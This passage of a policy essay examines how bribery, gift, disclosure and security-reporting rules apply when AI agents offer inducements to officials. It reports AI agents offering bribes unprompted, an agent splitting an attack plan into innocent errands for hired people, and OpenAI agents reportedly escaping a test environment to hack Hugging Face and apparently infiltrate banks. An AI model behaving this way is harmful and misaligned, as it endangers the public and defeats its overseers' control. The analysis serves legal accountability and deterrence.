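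This limits what recipient-side rules can do about the harms in Grace's essay. The client in her essay who hires a cheap AI lawyer has no duty to refuse. A law requiring everyone to weigh humanity's interests before accepting a useful service would be unworkable, because nobody could tell which services it forbade.

### When nobody stands behind the offer

If a property developer tells his AI agent to bribe an official and she accepts, the case is ordinary because he intended the bribe. The case is harder when the user asks only for a quick decision on a permit and the agent offers the bribe unprompted, because the giver's offence requires an intention to influence and the user had none.

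*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines the same difficulty, mostly under UK law, in crimes that an AI agent organises by hiring people. The agent cannot be guilty because the law does not treat it as a person with a mind. The developer and the user may not have foreseen the crime. The hired people are guilty only if they know enough about what they are helping with.

Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person. Of the 20 results, one is clear liability, ten depend on someone's knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no liability. This tally overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are results for the agent itself. It also doesn't show how common each scenario would be.

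The gap is widest when an AI agent divides a plan into harmless errands. In one of Krook's examples, different people buy fertiliser and a backpack, rent storage space and find out where a sporting event will take place. None of them knows the AI agent is planning an attack, so they are "innocent agents" in law. But someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty.

Unlike these errand runners, a bribed official understands the deal. The inducement works because of that understanding, which also supplies the guilty knowledge. Under the main federal statute, a prosecutor has to prove that she intended to be influenced, but the recipient's offence does not specify who the giver is. The Williams case supports this reading. The supposed bribers were working for the FBI and had no real wish to bribe a senator, but his conviction stood because he had meant to sell his influence.

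Some other laws do mention the giver. The version of the foreign-bribery law printed in the U.S. Code in 2024 covers officials who accept something from "any person" in the United States, or from certain companies and individuals connected with the country. The Department of Justice's *FCPA Resource Guide* describes the amended law as covering benefits "from certain individuals and entities". The federal law that applies to city officials also covers accepting something "from any person", and the federal gift rules assume that the source is a person.

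The permit official's lawyer could argue that software is not a person. A prosecutor would reply that the benefit came from the user or company that ran the agent and paid for its computing, whatever they intended. That reply is fairly strong for a company's assistant but weaker for an agent that pays for its own computing and has no identifiable owner. Legislators could settle the matter with a short amendment making the source of the benefit irrelevant.

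Punishing only the recipient still leaves a large gap in deterrence. Suppose each corrupt offer gives a human briber a 1% chance of prosecution. His chance of escaping after 100 offers is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and after 500 offers it is less than 1%. An agent with no guilty human behind it can make 500 offers without anyone risking prison for them. It can be shut down, but that may not deter it. Prosecutors also lose a familiar tactic, since they cannot offer an agent leniency to testify against the official. Its logs might be better evidence than a nervous accomplice, if anyone kept them.

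Krook's proposals would put some of the risk back on people. Users would be strictly liable for dangers that have become common knowledge, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable if it escapes. People who take work from agents might also have a duty to take reasonable care, such as by asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money. This duty would extend the law on recipients well beyond officials, but it would be hard to apply to someone who does a small errand for $15 and has no practical way to check its purpose.

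### What the OpenAI cases test

Two state actions against OpenAI in November 2026 bear on who is responsible for an agent's conduct, though neither is about inducements. In one, California sued on 16 November over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* presents the suit as a dispute over whether developers can be held accountable for what their autonomous systems do.

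California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both civil claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state does not need to show that the agents had intentions or that OpenAI wanted the attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to test its models. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

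If this approach succeeds, a state could use it against a company that knew its agents were offering officials free work and failed to stop them. The state could rely on the company's own negligence where intent is missing. Each publicised incident would also make it harder for later companies to claim they didn't expect their agents to do this.

The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times, which would come to about $200,000 if each time counted as one violation. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the complaint also lists about 17,600 actions by the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If each action counted, the penalty would be about $44 million.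 The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could matter more than either sum. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

Arizona's investigation is closer to Krook's question because it is criminal. Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said that her office was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the other companies or the banks, and what the agents allegedly did is not public. The investigation may end without charges, but if the state charges an offence that requires knowledge or intent, a court may have to decide whose knowledge or intent counts.

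Mayes had already sued OpenAI in October under Arizona's consumer fraud law. Her office alleges that ChatGPT has hidden design features that make it extremely agreeable and attract minors. That suit is closer to the issue of emotional rapport than the other two, but it also concerns the company that supplies the product rather than what any user agreed to do.

### The register of payments to doctors

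A rule can require disclosure of benefits without forbidding them. Under Open Payments, the US register that supplied the data for the study of drug company meals, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors, certain other clinicians and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports. Although the register is about recipients, a doctor who accepts a benefit has nothing to file.

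The duty covers a "transfer of value", which includes services, travel and food as well as money. A company can leave out small items unless their total for the year exceeds a separate limit. The limits were originally $10 per item and $100 per year, but they rise with inflation and were $13.46 and $134.54 in 2025. A company that bought a doctor eleven $12 lunches that year, for a total of $132, could have left them all out, but a twelfth would have made all of them reportable.

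Several exclusions matter for AI. Companies do not have to report samples intended for patients, educational materials that directly benefit patients, or transfers between people who have a purely personal relationship, such as a present to a doctor from a husband who works for a drug company. A drug company could not plausibly claim the personal-relationship exclusion for its chatbot, but the exclusion shows that the register's designers were not trying to record affection.

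If a drug company's assistant drafts a doctor's insurance appeals for free, the company should report the work at its market price, even if the computing cost only a few cents. If the assistant also asks about the doctor's children and praises her judgement, that attention has no price to report. An agent with no drug company behind it would have no reporting duty, however much work it did.

### Reporting contact instead of value

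Intelligence agencies have long worried about relationships in which nothing of measurable value changes hands. In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, requires people with access to classified information to report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". The requirement applies whether the two meet in person or only online.

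A reporting duty of this kind covers both rapport and gratitude. An employee who has come to love someone, or who feels indebted after a series of small favours, must report the tie even if no single favour was worth $20. Nobody has to prove an exchange. The report lets security officers ask questions before the other party has requested anything, whereas bribery investigations usually start after the deal.

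But the duty depends on who the other party is. Tai Shen Kuo, who befriended the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen, was a naturalised American citizen, so a rule about foreign nationals would not have required Bergersen to report the friendship. An AI companion is not a foreign national either. The directive would cover the companion more clearly if the employee suspected that a foreign intelligence service was running it.

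Another part of the directive fits AI better. It requires cleared staff to report attempts to obtain classified information by elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement, "regardless of means". If a chatbot offers an analyst free help with her mortgage application and asks for a secret document in return, she must report the request even though it came from a chatbot. This duty would not cover months of friendly conversation before the request.

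Extending the reporting duty to all contact with an AI would overwhelm any agency. Suppose 10,000 employees each consult an AI five times a day and report every conversation. If security staff spend one minute on each of the 50,000 reports, they need about 833 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. Nearly all the reports would be about routine work such as spreadsheets and emails. At an AI company, where talking to models is much of the job, contact with an AI would be too common to be a useful trigger for reporting.

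A duty to report close personal ties to an AI would take far less staff time. If the 10,000 employees sought company or support from AI as often as the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey, about 800 would do so weekly. Each would report once, and again only when something important changed. The loss of privacy would be a much bigger drawback than the staff time. Many people would hate to tell a security officer that they confide in a chatbot, and some would hide it or give up support that was helping them. Anyone who discovered a hidden relationship could also use it to blackmail the employee.

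A duty to report approaches is more promising because it burdens honest staff less. It could apply when an AI offers an employee a benefit, or pressures her, in connection with a decision she makes or information she must protect. If an agent contacts officials one after another and 1% of those who refuse report the offer, about 100 will refuse, on average, before the first report. If a clear duty raises the share to 20%, the average falls to five. An official who wants the free work may still keep quiet, but the agent is much less likely to reach her before somebody else reports it.

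No AI company or government agency appears to have published a rule that specifically asks staff to report offers or pressure from AI systems. US federal employees already have a general duty to disclose corruption, which an unlawful offer from an AI could trigger. OpenAI published a framework in September 2026, but it commits the company to inform others about incidents in which its agents misbehave. Those incidents could include an agent's attempt to win over an employee, if the employee mentioned it.

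### How far each rule reaches

The table assumes that the recipient is a public official and that the rule does not require a human giver.

| Channel | Bribery law | Gift rule based on market price | Duty to report approaches or close ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, if she gives an official act in return | Only if the information has a price | Yes, if the agent links it to her duties |
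| Services and favours | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, even without a condition | Yes, if the agent links them to her duties or she feels indebted |
| Reputation | Yes, if she values the publicity and trades for it | Promotion that people normally buy, but not praise | Little, if the agent praises her publicly and never contacts her |
| Emotional rapport | In principle, but the exchange is very hard to prove | No | Yes, if the duty covers ties to an AI |
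| Promises | Yes, from the moment she agrees | Seldom before delivery | Yes, if the promise is linked to her duties |

Unlike identity and disclosure rules, bribery law in principle covers every channel, and it can reach an official who deals with an anonymous agent on her own computer. Its weakness is detection, since it raises the price of her signature to $21,050 only if she believes the chance of conviction is 2%. If she thinks nobody will ever read her conversations with the agent, and puts the chance at one in 10,000, the expected penalty is $100 and she will sign for a little over $1,150.

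A gift rule is easier to enforce because it requires no proof of a bargain, but someone still has to notice the gift. Auditors can find a holiday or a new car more easily than help with a tax return. A reporting duty relies on honest people to expose offers that others might accept, so it works best against an agent that approaches many officials and would do much less against one that approaches only those likely to accept.
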